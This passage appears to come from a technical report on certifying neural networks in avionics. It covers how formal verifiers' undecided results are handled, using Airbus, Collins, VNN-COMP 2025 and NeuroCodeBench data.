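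Caveat often cannot complete a proof by itself. The engineer then opens an interactive tool and transforms the unfinished formula in steps controlled by Caveat, until the formula reduces to "true" or the engineer learns why it can't.

*Proving Temporal Properties at Code Level for Basic Operators of Control/Command Programs* (Baudin, Delmas and colleagues, 2008) describes a component that switches its output on only after its input has been on for a set number of clock ticks. Caveat automatically proved one of the three requirements, which covers the case in which the input is off. It could not directly prove the other two because they depend on an unstated fact, that the variable `count` always equals the number of ticks for which the input has been on. The engineers stated this as a property, proved it with Caveat, and used it to prove the two remaining requirements.

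Caveat required a proof of the additional property too, so nobody had to rely on the engineers' claim that it held. This is a major advantage over a written justification, where an engineer's mistake enters the evidence directly.

Some functions are unsuitable for proof. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes a later Airbus process that combines proof with testing. Engineers either prove each function correct or test it until the tests meet the structural coverage criterion for the software's level, and a configuration file records which method applies. A compiler can translate the same formal requirements into a proof task or test checks, so engineers can change the method without changing the design.

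In this process, unit proof could verify about 90 per cent of the implementation. About 90 per cent of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had described what each loop does, and engineers could help with the rest by supplying proof tactics. Brahmi and colleagues recommend testing for assembly language and less standard C code. The same rule covers failed proofs, although they do not single out this case. Any function without a proof has to be tested, so none is left undecided.

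Dassault Aviation instead used a second method of proof. In experiments on flight control software for its Falcon business jets, engineers wanted to show that a few hundred assertions held even with abnormal inputs. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85 per cent of them, and deductive proof the rest. An expert took about a month to set up the analysis, including the time spent finding a few extra assertions without which the results would have been inconclusive. The engineers who verify the model could then repeat the analysis for new versions, at least until the algorithms changed substantially.

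### The simulated qualification of Kind 2

Astrée's undecided results resemble the "unknown" verdicts of bound propagation. A model checker's undecided results can be closer to timeouts, because it tries to prove that a property holds in every state a system can reach, and may never finish if there are too many states.

NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study from 2014 to 2016 in which Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of a model checker called Kind 2. They published the resulting documents as examples for applicants and authorities. Because the qualification was simulated, the study can't show that an authority would accept the tool.

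*Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, 2017) presents two approaches. In the first, the applicant qualifies the model checker, Kind 2. In the second, Kind 2 also produces a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program can check, and the applicant qualifies that program instead of Kind 2.

If the applicant qualifies Kind 2, the TOR need to ensure that a timeout or crash can never appear as a proof. If the applicant relies on checked certificates instead, an undecided property produces nothing for the checker to accept, so a fault in Kind 2 cannot turn it into a proof unless the checker is faulty too. But the checker cannot detect a missing certificate without a list of those expected, so someone still has to compare the accepted certificates with the full list of requirements. A neural network verifier would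 need the same comparison, and thousands of instances may make a gap harder to notice.

### Does the comparison with neural networks hold?

In all the Airbus examples, engineers could use their knowledge of how people had designed the code. They knew that two table positions were neighbours because a programmer had written one as the other plus 1, and they knew why someone had introduced count. Engineers have no comparable knowledge of a trained network, because an optimisation procedure chose its weights. They can follow the computed ranges through the layers to the neuron where they widen, but finding this loose bound usually gives no reason to believe that the property is true, so they have nothing to write in the kind of justification that Polyspace and SPARK accept.

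This is a serious objection to treating an undecided region like an orange check. It applies less strongly to the methods that removed most of Astrée's alarms:

| Alarms | What happened to them | Counterpart for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | A new setting made the analysis more precise | A verifier with tighter bounds |
| 316 | Separate analysis of each case removed them | Branch and bound |
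| 11 | They remained after both changes, and some were true | Counterexamples and regions that stay undecided |

About 98 per cent of the alarms disappeared through changes that have a direct counterpart for neural networks. The engineers had to read the code to find where to split it, whereas a neural network verifier chooses its splits automatically. But the interpolation function needed only one case for each table position, while halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 regions, and halving them four times gives about a million. Some regions will probably remain undecided.

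Testing the undecided regions is the counterpart of Airbus's switch from proof to unit tests. Engineers use structural coverage to judge when they have tested ordinary code enough, but it is much less useful for a network. The program that runs a network performs mostly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a handful of tests can execute almost every line while leaving nearly all of an undecided region untested. An applicant needs a different criterion for when to stop, probably a statistical one. Testing can at least disprove a false property by finding a counterexample.

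The remaining option is to exclude the region. Airbus's rule is a precedent because it let engineers close an alarm by proving that the error was impossible in the program's real environment. For a network, engineers would have to show that the region lies outside the ODD, or add a monitor that hands control to another system when the inputs enter the region. DO-333's requirement to justify assumptions would apply to the first approach. With the second, the applicant also has to verify the monitor and the other system.

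Ruling out an unproved case because it cannot occur in operation can be easier for a network than for code. An Astrée alarm typically concerns an internal variable, which an engineer has to trace back to the program's inputs. An undecided region of an ACAS Xu network is already defined by the network's inputs, such as distances, angles and speeds. An expert can therefore see which encounters are affected and judge whether aircraft meet them, even though nobody can inspect the network's reasons for its advice in that region.

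None of this helps much with an image network, where the region might contain every small change to the pixels of one runway photograph. No operating limitation could keep an aircraft out of such a region, and excluding one photograph would not show how the network behaves on the next.

A violated property is also harder to fix in a neural network than in a program. A correct program has no run-time errors, so Airbus could aim for zero alarms and expect to fix the true ones by editing the code. A useful network may violate some of its properties in places, and correcting it usually means retraining it and running every proof again. Airbus faced a milder form of this problem, because a new version of a program could bring back alarms that the engineers had already removed.

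Undecided network instances are easier to deal with than alarms in one respect. After an alarm, Astrée's analysis of the later code depends on the assumption that the error did not occur. A timeout on one region of a network does not affect the proofs for other regions, so an applicant can keep those proofs as long as the record identifies exactly which regions they cover.

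## Undecided instances in the neural network verification competition

Airbus learned how many alarms Astrée raised by running the tool on its own program. An applicant who has not yet chosen a neural network verifier can get a first idea of how often such tools fail to reach an answer from the annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the latest edition, held in Lisbon. The organisers planned it along similar lines to the previous ones, according to *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026).

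In the 2025 edition, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, which are sets of related instances. Sixteen benchmarks formed the regular track and nine the extended track.

### What the scoring rewards

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits for one benchmark must total no more than six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict of "verified" or "violated" and nothing for an inconclusive one. It loses 150 points for a wrong verdict.

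Suppose that a tool has run out of ideas on an instance but believes with probability p that the property holds. If it guesses "verified", its expected score is

10p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 15/16, or about 94 per cent. The real threshold is lower still. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a false "verified" costs points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The penalty is a sensible deterrent in a contest, but an authority would hardly accept as proof a verdict with a one-in-sixteen chance of being false.

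Two of the 2025 entrants used some methods that do not prove their results. SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and may then report "verified". Its developer describes this verdict as high-confidence but unsound. NNV mostly uses sound methods, but its team added a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which has 200 instances based on small photographs in 100 classes. It reported 190 as verified, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, reported counterexamples for 29. Together these exceed 200, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. Kaulen and colleagues explain that rounding made some counterexamples violate a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published a second ranking, which accepts a counterexample that comes within one millionth of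 a violation. In this ranking, 19 of NNV's proofs count as wrong, and its points on the benchmark fall from 1,900 to −1,140.

The final score also doesn't show how many instances were left undecided. On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 and the others receive a proportion of that, even if the best tool decided few instances. In the second ranking, α,β-CROWN scored the maximum 1,600 on the regular track but left 124 instances undecided. Reporting the bound a tool had proved when time ran out doesn't raise its score.

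### How much the tools left undecided in 2025

On the regular track, α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 instances, NeuralSAT 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. The competition's results list these totals under "instances verified", but they include violations. α,β-CROWN verified 1,493 instances and found counterexamples for the other 1,082, so anyone who reported 2,575 verified instances in a certification document would be claiming proofs of 1,082 false properties.

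Kaulen and colleagues report the percentage of instances that each tool solved on each benchmark, but not the total number of instances. For example, α,β-CROWN decided 129 CIFAR-100 instances, or 64.5 per cent, so that benchmark must contain 200. By this calculation, the 16 benchmarks contain 2,699 instances, and α,β-CROWN left 4.6 per cent of them undecided.

The calculation needs more care for the other tools, because most of them did not enter every benchmark. For example, nnenum entered 11. Dividing its 1,596 decided instances by 2,699 would suggest that it left 41 per cent undecided, but more than 500 of those instances belong to benchmarks that it never attempted. On the benchmarks it entered, the figure is 26 per cent. The table counts only benchmarks that a tool entered, and uses the second ranking to decide which verdicts were wrong:

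| Tool | Benchmarks entered | Instances | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Undecided fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 2,699 | 2,575 | 0 | 124 | 4.6% |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 2,699 | 2,425 | 17 | 257 | 9.5% |
| SobolBox | 9 | 1,747 | 1,057 | 437 | 253 | 14.5% |
| PyRAT | 15 | 2,649 | 2,090 | 2 | 557 | 21.0% |
| CORA | 14 | 2,484 | 1,854 | 20 | 610 | 24.6% |
| nnenum | 11 | 2,165 | 1,596 | 0 | 569 | 26.3% |
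| NNV | 15 | 2,649 | 1,082 | 19 | 1,548 | 58.4% |

SobolBox has the third-smallest undecided fraction, but 29 per cent of its definitive verdicts were wrong, counting any claim of a violation without a valid counterexample as wrong. A tool can reduce its undecided fraction by guessing, so the fraction is only worth comparing between sound tools.

Even tools designed to be sound reported some false properties as verified. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, consists of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hidden from the usual searches. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples for all 50. NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 30 and reported another 12 properties as verified. CORA found none and reported 18 as verified. The two tools' 30 false proofs earned points in the main ranking.

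### Where the undecided instances are

All 124 instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided come from four image classification benchmarks, where they make up 18 per cent of the total. It decided everything in the other 12. Six contrasting benchmarks show how much the undecided fraction varies with the network and the tool:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
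| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| SafeNLP (sentence classification) | 1,080 | 0% | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| SAT ReLU (synthetic logic puzzles) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 194 | 0% | 38.1% | 79.4% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 200 | 12.5% | 23.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 200 | 35.5% | 42.0% | 57.0% |

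In the NN4Sys row, PyRAT left four-fifths of the instances undecided and α,β-CROWN left none, so inconclusive results from one tool don't show that a network is unverifiable. The photographs were difficult for all three tools.

The overall figure of 4.6 per cent also depends on how many instances each benchmark contains. SafeNLP accounts for 40 per cent of the regular track, and α,β-CROWN decided all of it. Without SafeNLP, the undecided fraction rises to 7.7 per cent. If every benchmark has equal weight, the fraction is 4.0 per cent. None of these weightings reflects how often an aircraft would encounter these inputs.

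### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2025

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, which cover properties φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and φ5 to φ10 on one network each. In the original 2017 runs, Reluplex took days on some instances and timed out on φ7 and on four of the networks for φ1. Those runs don't give an exact undecided fraction to compare with later results, because the Reluplex team checked φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks only in later work.

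In 2025 the limit was 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each decided all 186 instances, verifying 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. PyRAT missed one of the violations. CORA left three instances undecided, and NNV left 76, or 41 per cent.

Most of these runs probably finished well within the limit. On the first instance in the list, nnenum took 1.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.5 seconds, much of it start-up time. Faster hardware must account for some of the progress since 2017, but a graphics processor was not essential, since nnenum ran without one.

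An engineer who had filed the five inconclusive verdicts from 2017 could therefore have settled them all by running a later tool. This is a good reason to store undecided instances in a form that other tools can read. VNN-COMP requires the ONNX format for networks and VNN-LIB for properties, so a new verifier that supports both can run an old instance without translation.

Verifiers may not have made the same progress on other networks of similar size. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, and its networks and properties have been public since 2017, so developers have had eight years to improve their tools on them. Results on another 2025 benchmark, Relusplitter, suggest that such success can be fragile. Relusplitter takes instances from ACAS Xu and three other older benchmarks and rewrites the networks to compute exactly the same function with more unstable neurons. This doesn't change whether a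 property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN left 22 per cent of this benchmark undecided and PyRAT 65 per cent. nnenum, which had decided every ACAS Xu instance, decided only 24 of the 220. The rewriting may not explain the whole difference, because the other three sources may have been harder than ACAS Xu to begin with.

### Why the fractions do not carry over to an application

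Benchmark proposers often remove easy instances, because an instance that every tool decides does not help distinguish good verifiers from one another. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN's developers removed the images for which plain CROWN could prove the property. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18 per cent for CIFAR-100, to catch unsound tools. For a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, they removed the images with easy proofs and every image for which a standard attack found a counterexample.

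The effect of such a filter is easy to calculate. Let e be the share of instances that the filter removes, all of them decidable, and let b be the undecided fraction among those that remain. The undecided fraction of the original set is then

u = (1 − e)b.

On the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN left 75 of 200 instances undecided, so b is 37.5 per cent. The value of u would be 7.5 per cent if the filter had removed 80 per cent of the images, and 30 per cent if it had removed 20 per cent. The benchmark's description does not state e, so the published counts alone are not enough to calculate u.

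Other choices make the results look better than those an applicant should expect. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and teams have reason to prefer benchmarks their tools can handle. On the nine benchmarks of the extended track, α,β-CROWN left 143 of 749 instances undecided, or 19 per cent, about four times its fraction on the regular track. PyRAT was the only other tool to enter at least seven of the nine.

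Entrants also know in advance what kinds of networks and properties the benchmarks contain, although they must choose their settings before the organisers publish the final instances. NNV's team adapts its method to each benchmark, and PyRAT's team selects different modes for different benchmarks. NeuralSAT's developers state that their tool needs no tuning. If so, its results would be a better guide for an engineer with a new network and no expert help. The organisers have listed reducing tuning among their ideas for future editions.

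The mix of true and false properties is artificial too. Half of the SAT ReLU instances are false by design, and another benchmark, TLL Verify Bench, generates its properties with a random procedure that favours ones with counterexamples. An applicant would normally fix the obvious violations before attempting proofs, so most of the remaining properties would be true and would each need a full proof rather than a single counterexample.

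Time limits are set to fit the contest. SafeNLP has 1,080 instances at 20 seconds each, for a total of exactly six hours. A benchmark of traffic sign networks takes the same six hours with 45 instances at 480 seconds each. An instance in the second benchmark gets 24 times as long, mainly because it shares the six hours with fewer others. The CORA team set a short limit for its own benchmark to encourage fast verification. An applicant with a few hundred properties and a year until certification could allow a day for each, although the earlier results suggest that extra time alone would resolve only some of the timeouts.

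For these reasons, an applicant cannot use an undecided fraction from VNN-COMP as an estimate for an aircraft function. The results are more useful for choosing which verifiers to try. The certification evidence should include the fraction that the applicant measures on the real network and properties, with the tool version and settings it intends to rely on.

### Software verifiers on neural network code

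Most verifiers in VNN-COMP analyse a mathematical description of the network, in which numbers have unlimited precision. An aircraft runs a program that rounds after every operation. A property can hold for the description and fail for the program, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, demonstrate with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of a ReLU:

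SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. Such errors are tiny, but they can accumulate over many layers.

One remedy is to verify the program itself with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well this works. Its 912 instances are written in C and range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property to be verified is true in 450 instances and false in 462. The researchers established most of these answers by construction or by trying every possible input. For the networks they took from VNN-COMP, they relied on counterexamples and on the verdicts of neural network verifiers.

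They ran eight software verifiers, with limits of 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per instance:

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive | Undecided fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 | 46.1% |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 | 82.2% |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 | 78.4% |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 | 93.5% |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 | 95.9% |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 | 94.7% |
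| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 | 98.5% |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 | 99.0% |

The paper's text reports 440 inconclusive verdicts for CBMC, but the entries for CBMC in its results table add up to 420, and only 420 is consistent with a total of 912. On average across the eight tools, 86 per cent of verdicts were inconclusive, 11 per cent correct and 3 per cent wrong.

CBMC decided the most instances, but its 121 wrong verdicts would be disastrous under VNN-COMP's scoring. It would have 3,710 points for correct verdicts and lose 18,150 for wrong ones. ESBMC, with fewer than half as many correct verdicts, would come first with 1,620 points. (All the researchers are involved in ESBMC's development, though they report that they ran it unmodified, like the other tools.)

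All of CBMC's mistakes were false alarms, in which it reported a violation of a true property. These waste an engineer's time, but running the program on the reported input should expose them. PeSCo's ten mistakes are more dangerous because it reported false properties as verified. It gave only 34 "verified" verdicts, so nearly three in ten were false.

The labels on inconclusive verdicts are not always reliable either. CBMC returned 340 errors and no timeouts because it reports an error code when it runs out of time. An engineer who took the label literally might look for an unsupported function when the tool only needed more time. With 2LS, 894 of the 898 inconclusive verdicts were "unknown", which many of these tools return when they encounter a mathematical function they don't support, so more time would probably not help.

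In one experiment with CBMC, an applicant who chose the set-up with the lower undecided fraction would have chosen the less reliable one. Of the 912 instances, 180 call functions such as the exponential from C's standard mathematical library, and verifiers normally run without that library's code. CBMC gave a definitive verdict on 169 of the 180. When the researchers supplied the code of one such library, MUSL, the number of definitive verdicts fell to 57. Almost all of CBMC's wrong verdicts disappeared, while the number of correct ones hardly changed.

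Software verifiers did worst on whole networks. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 includes 331 instances from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft. CBMC decided 80 of them correctly, and the other seven tools decided none. Neural network verifiers had already reached verdicts on these properties, so the difficulty lies largely in reasoning about the exact arithmetic of the code. That arithmetic matters in practice. The researchers left two of the 208 properties violated in VNN-COMP out of the benchmark because none of the recorded counterexamples for those two violated the property when run through the C program.

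An applicant can therefore choose between two incomplete forms of evidence. A neural network verifier may decide nearly every property of the mathematical description, but someone still has to show that rounding in the real program cannot invalidate the proofs. A software verifier can avoid this step, but it currently leaves most properties of a complete network undecided. Tools such as PyRAT partly address the rounding problem because they can account for rounding in their bounds, but the order in which a particular program adds its numbers may still affect whether the proofs hold.

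A newer version of a verifier can decide fewer instances than an older one. Manino and colleagues ran past versions of ESBMC on the same 912 instances. The 2024 version decided 162 correctly, the 2025 version 231, and the 2026 version only 114. The 2025 version also gave ten wrong verdicts, while the other two gave none. Before that, a programming error had produced up to 295 wrong verdicts, and the developers discovered it only through an earlier edition of the benchmark. An applicant who switches to a new version during a project should therefore rerun every instance, including those the old version apparently proved.

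## Two aircraft maintenance networks: Airbus stress prediction and Collins remaining-life estimation

Airbus and Collins Aerospace, an American supplier of aircraft systems, have both run verifiers on their own neural networks. Both networks support maintenance decisions on the ground, where an error is less immediately dangerous than in flight control. Verifiers decided every instance Airbus tried, so its case is a good test of how strong the certification evidence is when no instances are left undecided.

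### Airbus: predicting stress from loads

Structural maintenance programmes are often designed for the worst case, on the assumption that every aircraft in a fleet has a similar flight history. Tailoring a programme to one aircraft requires calculating the stress that its own flights put on each part, but the usual simulations are too slow for routine use. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tested neural networks that approximate these simulations.

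Each network takes 216 numbers describing the loads on the aircraft and predicts 81 stresses. It has 330 ReLUs, split evenly between two hidden layers. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs but only five inputs. The engineers trained five versions, for between 2 and 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). All five were research prototypes, less mature than the networks Airbus was developing for actual use.

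The property is local stability: a small change in the loads should cause only a small change in the predicted stresses. Let x be a test point and x′ any input in which each load differs from its value in x by at most 5 per cent. For each of the 81 outputs fᵢ, the property requires

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, and

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 |fᵢ(x)| otherwise.

Airbus calls this the "bow tie", with a knot for small stresses and wings for larger ones. The numbers reflect safety requirements from its structural experts.

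The limit on how far a prediction may move roughly halves where the knot meets the wings, from 1 at a predicted stress of 10 to about 0.5 just above it. This may help explain why the engineers found counterexamples mainly in the wings and almost never in the knot. In the input region, each load varies in proportion to its own value, so the proofs do not cover any change to a load whose normalised value is 0.

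### Three methods in sequence

The engineers applied up to three methods to each of 1,000 test points, using the next method only on points that the previous one had not settled.

They began with an attack, which searches for a counterexample by taking 20 small steps in the direction that changes a chosen output fastest. The attack targets each output separately and tries to push it both above its upper limit and below its lower one. If the attack fails, a counterexample may still exist.

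The next step used CROWN, the bound propagation method described earlier, as implemented in Airbus's open-source library DECOMON. CROWN can prove that a point is stable but not that it is unstable.

A mixed-integer solver handled the remaining points. This kind of solver works with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that z enters an unstable neuron, l and u are the limits on z, and y is the neuron's output. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a set of slides on the same project, presents the standard encoding, which adds a switch d:

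y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ud, y ≤ z − l(1 − d), with d equal to 0 or 1.

The constraints force y to equal z when d is 1 and to equal 0 when d is 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. If d could take any value in between, they would describe the triangle relaxation instead. Requiring d to be a whole number therefore removes the approximation but brings back the exponential number of on/off combinations. Airbus's verifier can use this encoding or pass the ReLU directly to the commercial solver Gurobi.

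A further constraint requires at least one of the 81 outputs to reach its limit, so any solution Gurobi finds is a counterexample. The engineers allowed 300 seconds for each point, so they expected timeouts to be the only inconclusive verdicts from this stage.

Ducoffe and colleagues define completeness correctly when they describe these methods, but their summary of earlier research swaps the labels, listing CROWN as complete and Reluplex as incomplete. An engineer who copied that summary into the TOR would be requiring CROWN to decide every instance, which it cannot do.

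### What each method settled

Ducoffe and colleagues give full results for two of the five networks, one trained for 2 epochs and the other for 500:

| Network | Method | Points tested | Verified | Violated | Still undecided | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | Attack | 1,000 | – | 442 | 558 | 10.7 |
| 2 epochs | CROWN | 558 | 554 | – | 4 | 1.96 |
| 2 epochs | Mixed-integer solver | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.91 |
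| 500 epochs | Attack | 1,000 | – | 448 | 552 | 11.5 |
| 500 epochs | CROWN | 552 | 529 | – | 23 | 1.9 |
| 500 epochs | Mixed-integer solver | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 307 |

No point timed out. The whole sequence took 16.6 seconds for the first network and 320 seconds for the second on an Apple M2 Pro processor.

The mixed-integer verifier could have decided every point by itself, but it would have taken 267 seconds for the first network and 1,091 for the second. Much of the time saved came from the attack. Without it, CROWN and the solver took 267 and 827 seconds, because the solver had to find hundreds of counterexamples that the attack finds in moments.

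On the 500-epoch network, the last 23 points took 96 per cent of the total time, averaging 13 seconds each. The last four points on the 2-epoch network took about one second each. Longer training made the network harder to verify but no more stable, with 44.2 per cent of points unstable after 2 epochs and 44.8 per cent after 500.

The results also show that the meaning of "unknown" depends on what an engineer has already tried. CROWN alone left 446 of the 2-epoch network's 1,000 points undecided, and 442 of those were violations. On the 500-epoch network it left 471 undecided, of which 448 were violations. An "unknown" from CROWN was therefore a strong sign that the property was false. But once the attack had removed the violations, all 27 points that CROWN left undecided on the two networks were stable. A certification record should therefore list every method that the engineers ran on an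 undecided instance, including the ones that failed.

Treating such leftover points as stable without the final proof would be risky. Even if the 27 points were independent random cases, finding no violations among them would still be compatible with a violation rate of about 10 per cent among similar points. Ducoffe and colleagues also warn that they may need stronger attacks once their networks become more stable, because the remaining counterexamples may be harder to find.

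### No undecided points, but many violations

The verifier reached a verdict at every test point for both networks, but each network violated the property at more than 40% of the points. An applicant who reported only the undecided fraction, which was zero, would hide these violations.

Even the figure of zero depends on how the engineers divided the requirement into instances. They treated all 81 outputs at a test point as one property, so a single unstable output settled the point as violated, and they did not go on to prove anything about the other outputs there. If each output at each point counted as a separate instance, each network would have 81,000 instances. With 442 violated points and possibly only one known violation at each, as many as 35,360 of those instances (44 per cent) could have no verdict.

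The finer count would be useful because some outputs are much more vulnerable than others. In Ducoffe's slides, most outputs are naturally robust and about 40 per cent cause problems. An applicant might therefore propose using the network only for the stable outputs and keeping the slower simulation for the rest. This would require proofs for each output, including at the points where another output had failed.

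Ducoffe and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether the vulnerable outputs are relevant and whether the stability limits could be looser. Either change could be legitimate, but the applicant would have to justify it from the structural analysis. An authority would have little reason to accept a limit that the applicant relaxed because the network failed the original one.

Airbus has also tried to train more stable networks. One approach adds slightly altered loads to the training data, and another uses bounds from DECOMON as a penalty during training, as in the verifiable training methods described earlier. The engineers trained separate single-output networks in this way for five problematic outputs, and Ducoffe reports that the success rate of attacks fell by 5 to 10 per cent compared with the previous models.

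Stability does not guarantee accuracy, either. A network that predicted the same stress for every load would pass the bow-tie test at every point and be useless for maintenance. An applicant therefore needs to show accuracy separately, by comparing the predicted stresses with the simulation or with measurements.

### Collins: estimating the remaining life of a bearing

Collins and EASA published the report on their joint project, ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"), in April 2023. The report's main example is a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across different parts of its input.

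Collins also offered the estimator to researchers as a test problem. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe its trained models, test data and properties, which Collins has made public. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the company wanted to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together with a realistic example. The 2025 competition still included the benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues describe three versions of the network, which differ in number of filters and input size.

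The benchmark has three kinds of property. A robustness property limits how much the estimated life may change when between 2 and 16 inputs each change by 5 to 40 per cent. A monotonicity property restricts the direction in which the estimate may change. For example, an engineer might require that signs of greater wear never lead to a longer estimated life. The benchmark tests monotonicity with shifts of 5 to 20 per cent. An if-then property requires the estimate to lie in a certain range when the inputs lie in certain ranges. Its difficulty depends on how wide those ranges are.

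The settings for robustness cover a large range of difficulty, as a neuron in the first layer illustrates. Suppose that the neuron multiplies input xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, and that k inputs may each change by a fraction δ of their value. The number entering the neuron can then move up or down by at most

r = δ(|w₁x₁| + … + |wₖxₖ|).

If the k terms are about equal, moving from 2 inputs at 5 per cent to 16 inputs at 40 per cent makes r 64 times larger, which loosens the bounds. Splitting also takes much more computation, because halving the range of each altered input once gives 4 pieces with 2 inputs and 65,536 with 16. A network with more filters has more neurons to bound. The instances most likely to stay undecided are probably those between the narrowest and widest settings, as in König's experiments with image networks.

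*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-step method for the same estimator. It combines abstract interpretation, which computes bounds, with simulations that search for a counterexample. A true property has no counterexample to find, so it remains undecided if the bounds are too loose to prove it.

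Without a complete solver as a third step after the attack and CROWN, Airbus would have left 0.4 per cent of the points undecided on one network and 2.3 per cent on the other. Both networks are small and fully connected. The undecided share could be much larger for a deep convolutional network, and a complete solver would then have more points to settle and a harder problem at each.

Kirov and colleagues conclude from their numerical results that the approach is applicable. EASA is more cautious in its summary of ForMuLA. It accepts that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but lists the scalability and applicability of the tools as a challenge and calls for more research on networks with many inputs.

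When EASA announced the ForMuLA report, it described certain formal methods as an efficient means of meeting objectives in its concept paper. But according to the summary, the report does not recommend specific methods or tools. An applicant could therefore cite ForMuLA to support using formal methods in general, but would still have to justify the chosen verifier and how it handles undecided results.

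The rounding differences that complicated the 2025 competition can also affect networks that output a number, such as a stress or a lifetime. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues introduced a separate category for counterexamples that count as violations only if the check allows an output error of up to 0.0001. A tool that returns one still earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to reject another tool's proof. A similar category would suit a certification record, because a stress that exceeds its limit by 0.0001 is unlikely to matter to the structure, but an engineer should not treat that result as proof that the stress stays within the limit.

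### Deciding every instance and covering the operational design domain

Airbus and Collins both verified small regions around points from their test data. For the Collins network, Kirov and colleagues wanted to verify properties over the whole range of inputs, but used a representative set of local properties instead to make the problem manageable. They left calculating how much this substitution could miss to future work. For the Airbus network, Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their methods, as implemented, verify a finite number of points and cannot prove robustness over a continuous domain.

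An input outside every region has no verdict, not even an inconclusive one. The undecided fraction does not reflect this gap because it is calculated only from the instances that someone chose to run. An applicant could reduce the fraction by removing difficult regions from the list. The record therefore also needs the share of the ODD that lies inside at least one region, and the weighting used to calculate it.

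Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, distinguishes three questions about unintended behaviour. Stability concerns small changes around the training points. Generalisation concerns inputs that lie within the ODD but between those points. Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the ODD. Airbus's proofs address only stability, as do the properties that the Collins benchmark lists under "robustness", which also concern changes around a given point. An applicant who relied on the name alone might claim credit for behaviour near the ODD boundary using proofs about points well inside it.

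Airbus could not practically cover every combination of loads by adding test points, because the number of regions needed grows exponentially with the number of loads. A region around the value x extends from 0.95x to 1.05x, so 24 regions are enough to cover a single load that ranges from 1 to 10. Two such loads need 24², or 576, regions, and all 216 would need 24²¹⁶, or about 10²⁹⁸. If a load can also come arbitrarily close to 0, no finite number is enough, because the regions shrink in proportion to the load.

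That count is far too pessimistic for real flights, because the loads on an aircraft are related to one another and most of the combinations never occur. An applicant would still have to show which ones do occur, and the 1,000 test points alone do not establish that.

The test points can support a weaker claim. Airbus chose them to match the distribution of the training data and to represent the operating domain. If they are in effect a random sample of future operating points, the proportion that is stable estimates the proportion for all future operation. For the 2-epoch network, this estimate is 55.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 53 to 59 per cent. Undecided points would add to this uncertainty. If the engineers had stopped after CROWN on the 500-epoch network, they would have known only that between 52.9 and 55.2 per cent of the sample was stable.

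Even if all 1,000 points had been stable, up to about 0.3 per cent of operating points could still be unstable at the same level of confidence. The proofs are conclusive for the regions they cover, but extending the result to the rest of the ODD is a statistical inference that depends on the quality of the sample.

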